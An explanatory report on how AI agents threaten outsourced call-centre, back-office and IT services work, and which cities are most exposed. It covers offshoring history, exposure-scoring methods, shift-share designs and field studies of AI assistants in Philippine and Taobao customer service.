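# Which Regions Are Most Exposed When AI Automates Outsourced Knowledge Work

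## How call centres, back offices and IT services came to cluster in a few cities

Outsourced knowledge work is office work done on a computer or telephone for a client somewhere else, either by a contractor's employees or in a remote office that the client owns. Since the 1990s, companies in rich countries have sent much of it to a fairly small number of cities, including Manila, Bengaluru, Hyderabad and Kraków, as well as to cheaper cities at home. *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?*, a World Bank study (Bjurman Bergman and Wang, 2025), puts the workforce at more than 5 million in India and more than 1.6 million in the Philippines. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps instead of only drafting text for a person, can now do a growing part of this work. Which places would lose most if employers handed the work over to AI agents?

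A national average is a poor guide to which regions are most exposed. Suppose a country with 50 million workers loses 500,000 call-centre, back-office and IT services jobs, or 1% of its employment. If the losses are spread evenly, a city with a million workers loses 10,000 jobs, which it can probably absorb. If half the losses fall on that city, it loses 250,000 jobs, a quarter of its total, and the shopkeepers, landlords and bus drivers who depended on those salaries lose income too.

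### Four lines of work and two kinds of employer

Call-centre workers deal with a client's customers by telephone, chat or email. For example, they might take a call from someone whose broadband has stopped working and talk them through a restart. Back-office staff rarely speak to the customer. They process claims, payroll, invoices and accounts, and one of them might spend the day reading patients' charts and assigning the standard codes a hospital needs to bill an insurer. Contracting out such work is known as business process outsourcing, or BPO. *Went for Cost, Stayed for Quality?* (Dossani and Kenney, 2003) defines a business process as a complete service made up of separable activities. Handling a complaint, for instance, means understanding it, deciding what to do, doing it and checking that it worked. A company can send one of those activities abroad and keep the others.

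IT services staff maintain and test a client's software and look after its servers and networks. They typically reproduce a fault that a user has reported, correct the code and test it. In India and the Philippines, the industry refers to IT services and BPO together as IT-BPM. Security monitoring is a smaller and more specialised line of work. Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) watch a client's systems for attacks and sort the alerts. If an employee's account logs in from a new country, for example, an analyst has to find out whether the employee is travelling or somebody has stolen the password. Bjurman Bergman and Wang say that companies outsource call-centre and back-office work mainly because of cost, and security monitoring mainly for specialised skill and round-the-clock cover.

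*Offshoring, Reshoring, and the Evolving Geography of Jobs* (Broecke, 2024) distinguishes outsourcing, which depends on who owns the office, from offshoring, which depends on which country it is in, though people often use the terms interchangeably. An American insurer that hires a contractor in Ohio outsources without offshoring. If it opens its own office in Hyderabad, it offshores without outsourcing, and if it hires a contractor in Manila, it does both. The industry calls the company-owned office a global capability centre (GCC) or, in Europe, a shared service centre.

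According to *The Next Wave of Globalization* (Dossani and Kenney, 2006), companies choose to own the centre rather than hire a contractor when they want control over sensitive data and how staff do the work. A large company can also keep its own centre busy by assigning work to it, and it avoids paying a supplier's margin. But an in-house centre can easily become a contractor. General Electric's Indian centre employed over 12,000 people by late 2003, and the company then spun it off as Genpact, which sells to any client.

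### Why the work moved

Office work first moved within rich countries. In the 1960s, American firms shifted back-office work from big-city headquarters to small Midwestern towns, where wages were lower, unions weaker and accents neutral. Dossani and Kenney estimate that this saved perhaps 20–30%. But small towns soon ran out of people to hire, especially graduates. In the early 1970s, some programming went to Indian engineers, who worked at clients' offices abroad, and in the 1980s some credit-card processing and call handling moved to Latin America and the Caribbean.

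In the 1990s, managers "re-engineered" office work by breaking processes into standard steps and fixing the points at which one person hands over to the next. Scanners that handled 200 pages a minute turned paper forms into images that a clerk could open anywhere. Companies also replaced computer systems built in-house with standard packages such as SAP and Oracle, so a worker in Mumbai could learn one package and be useful to many employers.

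During the internet bubble, telecommunications companies laid far more international fibre-optic cable than they could fill, and their prices dropped sharply after the bubble burst. By 2003, a toll-free call to India cost an American company little more than the same call at home. In *Call center employees in the Philippines aren't worried about AI*, Lim (2025) quotes Laurent Junique, head of the contractor TDCX, making a similar point about the Philippines: "The real revolution was around telecommunications."

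Cheap telecom lines let employers take advantage of the wage gap, which Dossani and Kenney call the greatest single motive for moving work offshore. A claims adjuster at the insurer State Farm started on $1,500 a month in 2000, while an equivalent worker in India would have earned at most $300. A junior accountant at a large American firm earned $36,000–42,000 in 2003, against less than $9,000 in India. The outsourcers Dossani and Kenney interviewed assumed a saving of at least 40%. Some of the saving came from using fewer staff, because managers who study a process closely enough to move it tend to find unnecessary steps. Internal documents at one American technology firm showed 37% fewer staff on the transferred work.

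Low pay alone cannot explain where the work went, since the 44 least-developed countries together supplied only 0.2% of the world's exports of digitally delivered services in 2023. Bjurman Bergman and Wang attribute this to unreliable power, slow internet and a shortage of skills. Language narrowed the choice further. India and the Philippines could serve American and British clients in English, while Poland and Romania could serve the rest of Europe. Clients who want to talk to programmers during the working day prefer a nearby time zone, which favours Eastern Europe for European firms and Latin America for American ones, while those who want overnight cover prefer a distant one. Governments also offered generous tax incentives, looser rules on foreign ownership, and technology parks and free zones with dependable power and connections.

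### Why it gathered in a few cities

Offshore jobs went to a handful of metropolitan areas, even though wages were lower still in the countryside, partly because employers needed a large pool of workers, which the Midwestern towns had lacked. They chose cities of more than a million people, where universities kept up the supply of graduates and an employer could hire hundreds in a short time. Call centres in particular have high attrition, the share of staff who leave in a year, and need many potential replacements nearby. A big site also copes better with absences and sudden peaks in calls.

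Infrastructure also encouraged clustering. Companies in India in the early 2000s installed several layers of backup generators and hired fleets of private buses, at about $50 per employee per month, because they could not rely on the public grid or public transport. An office park can spread such costs over many tenants. Staff had to fly to the client's offices to learn a job before it moved, so being near an international airport was also valuable.

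Once a few employers had set up in a city, it was easier for others to follow. Dossani and Kenney describe an American technology company that opened an office in Gurgaon, outside Delhi, where many multinationals already ran similar offices. It drew on the experienced workers, lawyers, recruiters and telecommunications links already there. The office started with data entry in 2001. After a year its staff were working out how to resolve problems with suppliers' bills, and a year later they had taken on risk management.

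Managers also copied one another. American Express opened a back office in India in 1993, British Airways in 1996 and General Electric in 1997, and many more companies followed from 2000. Dossani and Kenney argue that well-known early arrivals made the choice look normal, as did consultants who recommended offshoring and sold services to carry it out. A manager who picked a city where General Electric had already succeeded could more easily defend the decision if things went wrong. Dossani and Kenney interviewed executives at several dozen firms in Mumbai, Delhi and Bangalore, so their evidence comes mostly from companies that had gone to the established places and stayed. The interviews are better evidence of how those managers thought than of how much copying mattered compared with wages and the supply of graduates.

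These centres could grow very fast because an office of computers needs little capital compared with a factory. Dell opened its first Indian call centre in June 2001 and had 10,000 employees there by April 2005. Needing little capital presumably also makes a centre easier to close. Bjurman Bergman and Wang report that strong demand has led firms to look for staff beyond the large cities.

### Two ways to find work that can move

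Before anyone measured which jobs AI could do, economists tried to work out which jobs could move abroad. Jensen and Kletzer (2010), in *Measuring Tradable Services and the Task Content of Offshorable Services Jobs*, looked at where services are located within the United States. Day-care centres and divorce lawyers are spread roughly in proportion to population, but insurance is concentrated in Hartford and futures trading in Chicago, so those cities must be selling these services to customers elsewhere. A service that is already traded between American cities could perhaps be traded between countries too.

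To apply the idea they took the 2000 US census, which records where people work, and computed for each industry and occupation a Gini coefficient, a standard measure of unevenness. With regions in order from the smallest share of the industry's jobs to the largest, it is

G = | 1 − Σᵢ (Yᵢ₋₁ + Yᵢ)(Dᵢ − Dᵢ₋₁) |

where Yᵢ is the cumulative share of the industry's jobs up to region i, and Dᵢ the cumulative share of demand for its output. G is zero when jobs follow demand exactly. Suppose two regions each account for half of demand. If they have 45% and 55% of the jobs, G is 0.05; if they have 10% and 90%, it is 0.4. Jensen and Kletzer treated anything from 0.1 upwards as tradable. They measured against demand, and not simply population, because a local supplier to a clustered industry will cluster along with it even if it never sells outside the area.

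This test classified all computer and mathematical jobs, and about 28% of jobs overall, as tradable. (The often-quoted figure of 38% comes from an earlier version of the work.) Yet it classified 93% of office and administrative jobs as not tradable, along with "business support services", the industry category that includes call centres. It therefore missed two of the four lines of work that had most visibly begun to leave. Jensen and Kletzer recognised the weakness, which is that a service may be easy to trade and still not cluster if nobody gains by doing it on a large scale in one place. In 2000 most employers also still kept their own clerks, so clerical jobs were spread as widely as employers were.

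So they added a second test, using a US government database that describes what each occupation involves. They scored jobs higher for handling information and using computers, and lower for dealing with the public, caring for people, inspecting things on site, solving problems and thinking creatively. With this test added, 64% of office and administrative employment fell into the most tradable group, with data-entry keyers and medical transcriptionists near the top. Gervais and Jensen (2013) refined the geographic idea in *The Tradability of Services*. They estimated trade costs from the mismatch between where firms produce and where customers buy, and found tradable services spread unevenly across American regions.

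In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, the Princeton economist Alan Blinder (2007) asked which services workers can deliver electronically over a long distance with little loss of quality. He and an assistant assessed 817 occupations by hand because he distrusted mechanical scores. Jensen and Kletzer's early rankings had made lawyers look highly tradable and data-entry keyers hardly tradable at all. For each occupation, Blinder asked whether the worker must be at a particular place in the United States, whether they must be near their work unit and, if so, whether the whole unit could go abroad. Computer programmers scored 100 out of 100, telemarketers 95, billing clerks 90 and bookkeeping clerks 84. Depending on where he drew the line, 22% to 29% of American jobs could in principle move abroad.

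These are judgements, and Blinder tested them by paying a human-resources professional to rate the occupations independently. The two agreed on whether a job could move at all in 587 of 799 cases, which is reasonable agreement but not enough to treat the ratings as measurements. Blinder and the economist Alan Krueger later ran a telephone survey, comparing three ways of classifying individual workers' jobs, and again found that about 25% could move. Broecke finds estimates from 11% to 38% across the literature, and much of the gap comes from differences in what researchers chose to count.

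Blinder insisted that only a fraction of these jobs would move abroad. Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, compared Blinder's offshorability scores with a decade of job growth in 414 occupations and found no relationship. People in the high-scoring jobs had instead become more likely to work from home inside the United States. Ozimek wrote the paper for Upwork, an online marketplace for remote freelancers, which has an interest in a reassuring conclusion. National job counts by occupation also cannot show whether a particular city lost its call centres.

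### Moving a job and automating it

An employer can move a job abroad only if the work can be delivered electronically, and can automate it only if a machine can do the work, which for the software of that period meant work that followed explicit rules. A shop can replace a cashier with a self-checkout machine, but it cannot move the cashier's job to Manila. Blinder's example of the reverse is a scientist at a drug company, whose job could go abroad although nobody could reduce it to a routine. The Blinder–Krueger survey found that routine work was no more offshorable than other work.

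One reason to expect AI agents to reach offshore work in particular is the kind of work companies sent abroad. Dossani and Kenney noticed in 2003 that many supposedly routine activities were not routine enough to automate, so companies looked for cheaper people to do them. A good deal of offshore work was therefore what older software could not finish, such as processing a claim with a missing form or helping a customer who explains the problem badly. AI agents do not need a rule written in advance for every such case.

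The other reason is that moving a job offshore required much of the preparation an AI agent needs. Somebody had to digitise the job's inputs, put it on standard software, write down the steps and set the handover points. A clerk in Bengaluru already sees the client's business only through a screen, and software can work through that screen too. Companies were already automating processes as they moved them, and the executives whom Dossani and Kenney interviewed said this saved 20–30%, on top of what they saved on wages. Junique recalls that password resets made up 10–15% of the calls TDCX took for one airline until automation removed them.

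Low pay drew the jobs to these cities, but it also makes replacing the workers less worthwhile, because an AI agent has to cost less than an already small salary. This is partly why Bjurman Bergman and Wang expect rich countries to feel the effects first. They add that the delay may be short, because most clients are in rich countries and can demand prices and speeds that contractors can meet only with AI.

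## How a region's exposure to AI is measured

A city's exposure to AI is how much of its work AI could do. Economists estimate it much as Blinder estimated how much work could move abroad. They grade each occupation and then count how many people in the city hold each job. High exposure need not mean lost jobs. *India's Jobs in Transition* (Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that wage employment in the most exposed fifth of India's non-farm occupations grew between 2018 and 2025, though by less than in the least exposed fifth.

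### From tasks to a regional score

The calculation starts with a list of the tasks in an occupation and a judgement of how far AI can do each one. Averaging those judgements gives the occupation a score, xₒ. If AI can do three of a claims clerk's five equally important tasks, the clerk's score is 0.6. The region's exposure is then the average score of its jobs:

E_r = Σₒ s_or xₒ

where s_or is the share of region r's workers who hold occupation o. Suppose 30% of a town's workers are claims clerks, who score 0.6, and the other 70% are drivers, who score 0.1. The town's exposure is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.25. Ahmed and colleagues scored every Indian state like this, taking the job mix from the national labour force survey.

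Because xₒ is the same everywhere, regions' measured exposure can differ only if their mix of jobs does. A call-centre worker in Manila gets the same score as one in Ohio, even if their daily tasks are very different.

### How researchers score an occupation

Most scores rely on O*NET, the US government database that Jensen and Kletzer used. For each of about 900 occupations, it lists 10 to 30 tasks, the abilities required and the working conditions (Hurulle and Ekanayake, 2026, *Interpreting AI Exposure Estimates*).

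Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, worked from abilities instead of tasks. They took ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and language modelling, and asked people on a crowdsourcing site how closely each one related to human abilities such as understanding speech. Adding up the answers gave each ability j an exposure Aⱼ. An occupation's score is the average over its abilities, weighted by how much of each ability the job requires (L) and how important it is (I):

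xₒ = Σⱼ Aⱼ Lⱼₒ Iⱼₒ / Σⱼ Lⱼₒ Iⱼₒ

The scores are rescaled so that the average occupation has a score of zero. Researchers can use them to rank cities, but not to say that one city is twice as exposed as another.

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) rates each task by whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would let a worker finish it in half the time or less without lowering the quality. Human raters and GPT-4 each rated the tasks. In the version that most later researchers use, a task counts fully if the model alone is enough and counts half if the model would need extra software built around it. An occupation with ten tasks, of which four count fully, four count half and two don't count, scores 0.6. On these scores, about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half.

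Eloundou and colleagues deliberately scored exposure without distinguishing between helping a worker and replacing one. If AI lets a customer service agent close twice as many complaints in an hour, the employer can handle twice as many complaints or employ half as many agents, and the score is the same either way.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) and a Polish research institute built an index that tries to separate jobs AI could automate from jobs it is more likely to assist. The index draws on nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations, a survey of 1,640 workers, expert reviewers and an AI model (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026, *Disruption without Dividend?*). For each occupation, it records the average exposure score of the tasks and how widely the scores vary. A clerk whose tasks nearly all score high has little left to do once AI takes them over. An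 office manager has some tasks that AI can do and others that it cannot, such as settling a dispute between colleagues, so AI is more likely to assist. The index sorts exposed occupations into four grades. Gmyrek and colleagues treat occupations in the top two grades as at risk of automation and those in the lower two as more likely to benefit from AI's help.

### Will AI assist the worker or replace them?

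Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, addressed the same problem by measuring complementarity, which is how far a job's setting makes AI likely to assist the worker instead of replacing them. They calculate it from O*NET's descriptions of working conditions, such as face-to-face contact and the consequences of a mistake, and from the amount of training the job needs. They then multiply Felten's exposure score by a factor that falls as complementarity rises.

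Judges and data-entry clerks both work with text that AI can process, but the public expects a person to be accountable for a prison sentence and cares less about who typed in an address. If both jobs had an exposure score of 0.8, multiplying it by a factor of 0.5 for the judge and 0.9 for the clerk would give adjusted scores of 0.4 and 0.72.

IMF economists have since applied the method to the Philippines, and researchers in the United States have added scores for how well workers could adapt to losing a job. Much call-centre and claims work probably has low complementarity, because the worker never meets the customer and follows the client's written procedure. But the measure depends on current customs and laws, and a client can quickly change the custom if it decides it no longer needs a person on the line.

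### Comparing the scores with actual use

Unlike these scores, which are all opinions about what AI could do, the Anthropic Economic Index starts from what people ask AI to do. Ahmed and colleagues say that, for the version they used, Anthropic took a random sample of anonymised conversations with its model Claude from one week in February 2026, including requests that came from other companies' software. An AI system matched the conversations to roughly 18,000 O*NET tasks, and the amount of use for an occupation's tasks determined its observed exposure.

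Across Indian occupations, observed use had a correlation of 0.76 with Felten's scores and 0.84 with Eloundou's, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. So people mostly use AI for the jobs that researchers had marked as exposed. But the measures agree partly because all three use O*NET's descriptions. The correlations also don't show that Indian workers use AI in these ways, because the conversations came from Claude's users in general and would not include a contractor that runs its calls on another company's model.

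The scores also agree fairly well with one another. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* compares six versions from the Felten, Eloundou and ILO teams and finds correlations between 0.55 and 0.91. Older measures, some of which predate language models, agree much less. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Frank and colleagues in which scores from the past decade had weak and sometimes negative correlations. No single score predicted unemployment risk well, but five combined explained about 30% of the differences between occupations.

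Two sets of scores can rank occupations in the same order but give different estimates of how much of the work AI can do. Yin and colleagues (2026) used Eloundou's instructions to have three newer models, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, rate exposure to AI. The highest average rating from any model was 3.6 times the lowest. The ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix physical and mental work, and least for purely physical or purely linguistic jobs. A ranking of cities by office work is therefore more reliable than an estimate that AI can do 40% of a city's work.

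### What an average hides

In city A, 20% of jobs score 0.8 and the rest score 0.2. In city B, every job scores 0.32. The two cities have the same exposure:

- City A: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32
- City B: 1 × 0.32 = 0.32

Now suppose that employers cut a quarter of all jobs that score above 0.7 and no others. City A loses 5% of its jobs, or 50,000 if it has a million workers, and city B loses none.

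More generally, if f(x) is the chance that a job with score x disappears, the share of jobs a region loses is

L_r = Σₒ s_or f(xₒ)

If f rises in a straight line from zero, so that a job with twice the score is twice as likely to be lost, the loss depends only on the average score and is the same in A and B. If few jobs are lost below some threshold score and many are lost above it, the number of jobs with scores near the top matters far more than the average. A threshold seems plausible where one person does many different tasks, because an employer who automates a third of a receptionist's work still needs the receptionist for the rest. The threshold is less sharp in an office where 3,000 people do the same work, because when a third of everyone's tasks are automated, a manager can give the remaining work to fewer people.

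A count of highly exposed jobs therefore belongs beside the average, and so does a measure of how far the city specialises. For this, economists use the location quotient, an industry's share of local jobs divided by its share of national jobs:

LQ_ir = (e_ir / e_r) / (e_i / e)

Here e_ir is the number of jobs in industry i in region r, e_r is the number of jobs in the region, e_i is the number of jobs in the industry nationwide, and e is the number of jobs in the country. If call centres provide 6% of a city's jobs and 1.5% of the nation's, the quotient is 4. A quotient above 1 means the region specialises in the industry. The same formula works for a group of occupations.

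A location quotient doesn't reflect the size of a region's workforce. If call centres employ 1.5% of workers nationally, a town of 2,000 workers with 200 call-centre jobs has a quotient of 6.7, while a metropolis of 5 million workers with 200,000 such jobs has a quotient of 2.7. Losing these jobs would do proportionally more damage to the town, but a thousand times as many people might need new work in the metropolis. Industry data can also miss a specialisation entirely, because statisticians may classify a bank's own remote call centre under banking.

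### Why a low national figure can hide a highly exposed city

The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones. It also expects AI to raise productivity in a further 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries. The equivalent figure for high-income countries is 18.7%, according to its press release *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). The estimates are counts of jobs in the ILO's exposure grades, so they show what AI could do, not how many workers will be laid off.

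The figure is lower for poorer countries mainly because more people there work outside offices. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, mostly in farming, shops and hospitality. The industries that AI could automate most easily, such as information technology, finance and business services, employ comparatively few people. Office workers in poorer countries are only slightly less exposed than those in richer ones. Gmyrek and colleagues put 32.5% of college graduates' jobs in low-income countries in one of the four exposed grades, compared with 37.7% in high-income countries.

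Multiplying the national figure by a city's location quotient gives the city's figure. Suppose AI could automate 4.5% of a country's jobs, matching the average, and the country's main services city has 6% of its workers but 30% of the jobs that AI could automate. The city's quotient for those jobs is 30 / 6, or 5. AI could therefore automate 5 × 4.5%, or 22.5%, of the city's jobs, well above the average for rich countries.

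### Weaknesses in the numbers

Nearly all the scores assume that people with the same job title do the same work in every country. Gmyrek and colleagues tested this using skills surveys from 46 countries. They found that workers in poorer countries did more manual work and less reading and problem-solving than people with the same title in rich ones. When they recalculated exposure from the tasks people reported, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka dropped in the ranking while Japan and Singapore rose. They conclude that standard scores exaggerate exposure in poorer countries.

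This correction is probably right for a clerk in a district land office. It is less convincing for someone in Manila who processes claims for an American insurer, using the insurer's software and following its rules. For 15 of the countries, Gmyrek and colleagues also inferred what workers do from how much they use a computer, and outsourced workers use one all day. The correction could be sound for a country as a whole and still make its outsourcing cities look less exposed than they are.

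Translating scores from one country's job codes to another's makes them less precise. Ahmed and colleagues had to convert the US scores using several lists of occupations, including two versions of the international one, and then take a simple average within each category that India's survey records. India's codes are based on the international system, which groups call-centre agents, travel consultants and hotel receptionists together as client information workers. They all get the same score, even though hotel receptionists have to work on site. O*NET also has no separate category for people who label the data used to train AI, a job that American companies often send abroad.

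Scores also go out of date. Eloundou and colleagues asked raters in 2023 whether a language model would speed up a task, not whether an AI agent could handle a case from start to finish. Hurulle and Ekanayake cite an estimate by Dominski and Lee (2025) that language models could do about 50% of a customer service representative's tasks in late 2022 and about 80% two years later. A city ranking based on 2023 scores may still be in roughly the right order, but the scores probably understate how much of the work AI can now do.

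A survey large enough for a country can be far too small for a city. The Polish sample that Gmyrek and colleagues used has 3,187 people, so a city with 5% of the population would supply about 160 of them. If 16 of those (10%) held highly exposed jobs, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 15% from sampling error alone. Census samples are much larger, but most countries hold a census only about every ten years.

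Gmyrek and colleagues list no survey of individual workers for the Philippines. In such cases, they took job totals for broad occupational groups and gave each group its average exposure score from a country with a similar economy. This is a reasonable way to fill gaps on a world map, but few countries have a call-centre industry as large as the Philippines', so the borrowed scores may come from clerks who do quite different work.

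When people work from home, the recorded location of their jobs can depend on the data source. A household survey counts people where they live, while payroll records usually place them at the employer's office. If a Manila contractor employs 500 people who take calls at home in another province, the payroll shows 500 jobs in Manila, but the shops and landlords that depend on those salaries are in the other province. American researchers often use commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work, but a fully remote worker may live several zones away from the office.

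### From exposure to estimated effects

Even a perfect exposure score would leave open how many jobs a given amount of exposure costs. To estimate that, economists compare regions using a shift-share design, which combines a national shift, such as the arrival of a technology, with each region's share of the jobs it affects. They fix the region's job mix at a date before the technology spread, since the later mix may already reflect its effects. They then calculate exposure and fit an equation such as

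Δy_r = α + βE_r + γZ_r + ε_r

where Δy_r is the change in the region's employment rate over the following years, Z_r stands for other features such as education levels, and ε_r is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient β is the extra change that goes with one more unit of exposure. If β were −10 percentage points, a city with an exposure of 0.42 would see its employment rate fall by one point more than a city with 0.32.

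The equation measures only differences between regions. If AI reduced employment by 2 points everywhere, the loss would be included in α along with the effects of all other national changes, and β would be zero.

β measures the effect of AI only if some part of the design is as good as random. In *Bartik Instruments* (2020), Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift apply this condition to the shares. After controlling for differences such as education, employment in places with many call-centre workers must be on course to change as it would elsewhere if AI had not arrived. Researchers can check whether it did so in the years before the technology arrived. The paper also shows that the estimate is a weighted average of separate estimates, one for each share, and how to calculate the weights. If programmers carry most of the weight, the study is in effect comparing cities that have many programmers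 with cities that have few, and anything else that affected programmers could also explain the result.

Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2022), in *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs*, rely on the national shifts instead. Call centres can be in unusual cities without biasing the estimate, as long as the size of each occupation's national shift is unrelated to other changes in the regions where that occupation is common. The method also needs many separate shifts, so that chance differences average out. The effective number of shifts is 1 / Σₒ wₒ², where wₒ is the occupation's average weight across regions. It equals 100 for a hundred occupations of equal weight, but is below 4 if a single occupation has more than half the total weight.

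AI fits both approaches badly. High exposure scores are far from random, because they go to educated people in office jobs that they could do from anywhere. ChatGPT also appeared in November 2022, when interest rates were rising and technology companies were starting to undo their pandemic hiring, so cities with many programmers might have lost jobs anyway. Since coding, clerical and customer service work have so much in common, hundreds of occupation codes may contain only a few independent shocks.

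Comparing outsourcing cities can also mislead because they compete for the same contracts. If AI lets a client close its centre in one city and handle the remaining calls from another, the first city loses jobs and the second gains some. Comparing the two would then overstate how many jobs AI had removed overall, even if it accurately showed how much worse the first city had done.

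## What AI agents do in call centres and back offices

AI agents now handle many simple customer requests from start to finish, and they do much of the reading and form-filling behind an insurance claim. People still handle cases that are unusual, disputed or expensive to get wrong.

### A customer call, step by step

Suppose a customer rings an online shop for a refund because her new boots arrived with a broken zip. Before 2023, a recorded menu would have told her to press 2 for returns and then put her in a queue. An AI agent transcribes her speech, identifies her request as a refund, and asks a question if anything is unclear. It transfers her to a worker if she asks for one, is very upset, or is on a line too noisy for the software to process her speech.

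Next, the shop has to check who she is. Older phone systems could recognise her number or check a PIN, and a worker then asked for her address. An AI agent can ask the same questions, compare her answers with the account and text her a code. A worker still has to help customers who have lost both their phone and their password. Workers also have to check callers who might be impostors, because letting a thief into an account costs far more than paying a worker for a few minutes.

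When a customer reports a problem, someone has to find out what went wrong. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the older tools on Taobao, a shopping platform owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. A chatbot fetched the customer's order and suggested a solution from a fixed set. If that failed, a worker took over, with the order history in a side panel and a library of stock replies to search by keyword. An AI agent can read the order, the delivery record and the returns policy together. It might find that a customer can still return faulty boots two days after the usual deadline, because the deadline doesn't apply to faulty goods. A worker takes the case if the records conflict or are in an old system that the agent cannot open.

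Before 2023, software could perform only actions that a programmer had fully scripted, such as resetting a password. An AI agent with access to a shop's payment system can issue a refund and order a return label. Shops usually cap the amount it can pay out and send anything above the cap or outside the policy to a worker, because they want a person to be accountable for the money. Resolving a problem can be slow even for people. Taobao's workers took 36 seconds on average to identify a problem, but the whole chat lasted nearly eight minutes, partly because they sometimes had to contact the seller or wait for approval.

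Call-centre workers used to type a summary after each call for whoever dealt with the customer next. Software now writes it from the transcript, which saves 30–60 seconds a call in the Philippine contact centres that Bjurman Bergman and Wang studied. Workers may still correct the summary, since they know what the customer meant.

### An insurance claim, from chart to payment

Say a man in Ohio breaks his wrist and goes to an emergency department. The hospital's contractor in Manila turns the doctor's notes into a claim, and the insurer decides whether to pay it.

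Before 2023, software could read printed text from known places on a form, and clerks typed in whatever it missed. AI models can read letters, tables and most handwriting in any layout. If a page is missing or illegible, a person usually has to ask the hospital for it.

The contractor then assigns the billing codes. Human coders used to do this, sometimes with software that suggested codes from keywords. Bjurman Bergman and Wang found that AI can handle most emergency records, which usually involve one doctor on one date. At first, coders confirm every code it suggests. After six months, according to the firms interviewed, people need to check only about 5% of the work. AI often fails when several doctors treated the patient or the treatment lasted several days.

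The AI also seems to make fewer mistakes than human coders, but its mistakes cost more. At one company, it failed to code certain procedures as critical care, so the insurer paid too little. A human coder would probably have got this right. Errors like these make firms reluctant to use AI on a large scale, even if it is accurate on average.

The contractor checks the claim before sending it. Older software could catch a blank field or two conflicting codes. An AI agent can also search the chart for a missing detail, fill in the insurer's web form and draft a question to the doctor. Only the doctor can answer the question, because the software cannot look up treatment that nobody wrote down.

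Insurers' computers already approved many simple claims before 2023, when the policy covered the treatment and the price matched the contract. Clerks handled the harder ones. AI can now read the notes attached to those claims and recommend a decision. Refusals on medical grounds, suspected fraud and very large claims still tend to go to a person, since a mistake could harm a patient or end in court.

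Bank transfers were automated long before AI, but clerks still matched each payment to a bill. An AI agent can now do that matching and draft an appeal if the insurer has paid less than expected. A worker steps in when the two sides disagree about what the contract means.

### When AI advises the worker

The most careful studies of AI in customer service concern assistants that suggest what a worker should write. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 support workers at a large company that sells business software to small American firms. Some worked for the company and others for contractors, and 89% were outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines. They answered technical questions in chats that took about 40 minutes each.

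The assistant used a version of GPT that its makers had trained further on the company's past chats, with extra weight on its best workers. It suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and the worker could use, edit or ignore what it offered. The company introduced it mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Only two people were available to train users, so members of the same team got access in different months. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare workers who had the assistant with colleagues who were still waiting, using the equation

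y_it = δ_t + α_i + βAI_it + γX_it + ε_it

Here y_it is the number of issues worker i resolved per hour in month t, and AI_it is 1 if the worker had the assistant and 0 if not. δ_t stands for anything that affected everyone that month, such as tax season. α_i is the worker's usual speed, X_it is how long they had been in the job, and ε_it is whatever is left unexplained. β is the change in issues resolved per hour associated with having the assistant.

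Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, a gain of roughly 0.3 on their previous rate of about 2.0. Novices and less skilled workers improved by about 30%, and workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The most skilled workers gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Workers kept some of the improvement when the assistant was out of service, so they had presumably learned from it.

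Managers chose which workers would train first, so access was not random. The equation allows for some workers always being faster than others, but not for managers picking people who were about to improve anyway. More importantly, the study tested AI that assisted workers rather than replacing them. A person was in charge of every chat, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that their results don't show what happens to employment.

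Ni and colleagues, two of whom work for Alibaba, ran a randomised trial on Taobao in early 2024. Alibaba gave 2,895 workers with less than a year's experience an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution, while 3,045 similar workers carried on without it. Workers with access identified problems 7.9% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter overall. Customers gave slightly higher ratings, yet were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

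The effect was small partly because workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat would shorten chats by 4.1%, still much less than the American company gained. Taobao's chats are short, its workers already had stock replies, and the assistant helped mainly with diagnosis, which takes less than a tenth of the time. An assistant is probably more valuable where diagnosing the problem is most of the job.

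The trial also found that Taobao's best workers performed worse with the assistant. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers contacted support again. These workers often handle several chats at once, and when they used the assistant, they took longer to return to each customer and reply.

### AI tools in Philippine contact centres

Bjurman Bergman and Wang interviewed managers and workers at Philippine firms that together employ more than 30,000 people in contact centres and back offices. The call summaries made these firms about 10% more efficient. New recruits practised on mock calls with software that identified their strengths and weaknesses. They reached the required standard 20% sooner, and fewer of them quit. Other software analyses real calls and shows each worker what to improve, a job that used to take up much of a team leader's week. These are the firms' own estimates, made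 without a comparison group like Taobao's.

Accent software changes how a worker sounds to the customer, so firms can hire people they would once have rejected, including in smaller cities outside Manila. But clear, neutral English is one of the Philippines' main advantages, and firms in countries with lower wages could use the same software to compete for its clients.

Many of these centres divide their work into three levels:

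- Level 1 covers basic requests, such as updating a customer's address.
- Level 2 needs specialist knowledge, for instance of hotel bookings or car rental.
- Level 3 includes fraud prevention and dealing with important clients.

The tasks AI has taken over are mostly at level 1. Some firms expected it to handle up to half of simple tasks and calls within three years, and companies planned to cut level 1 jobs by up to 10% in 2025.

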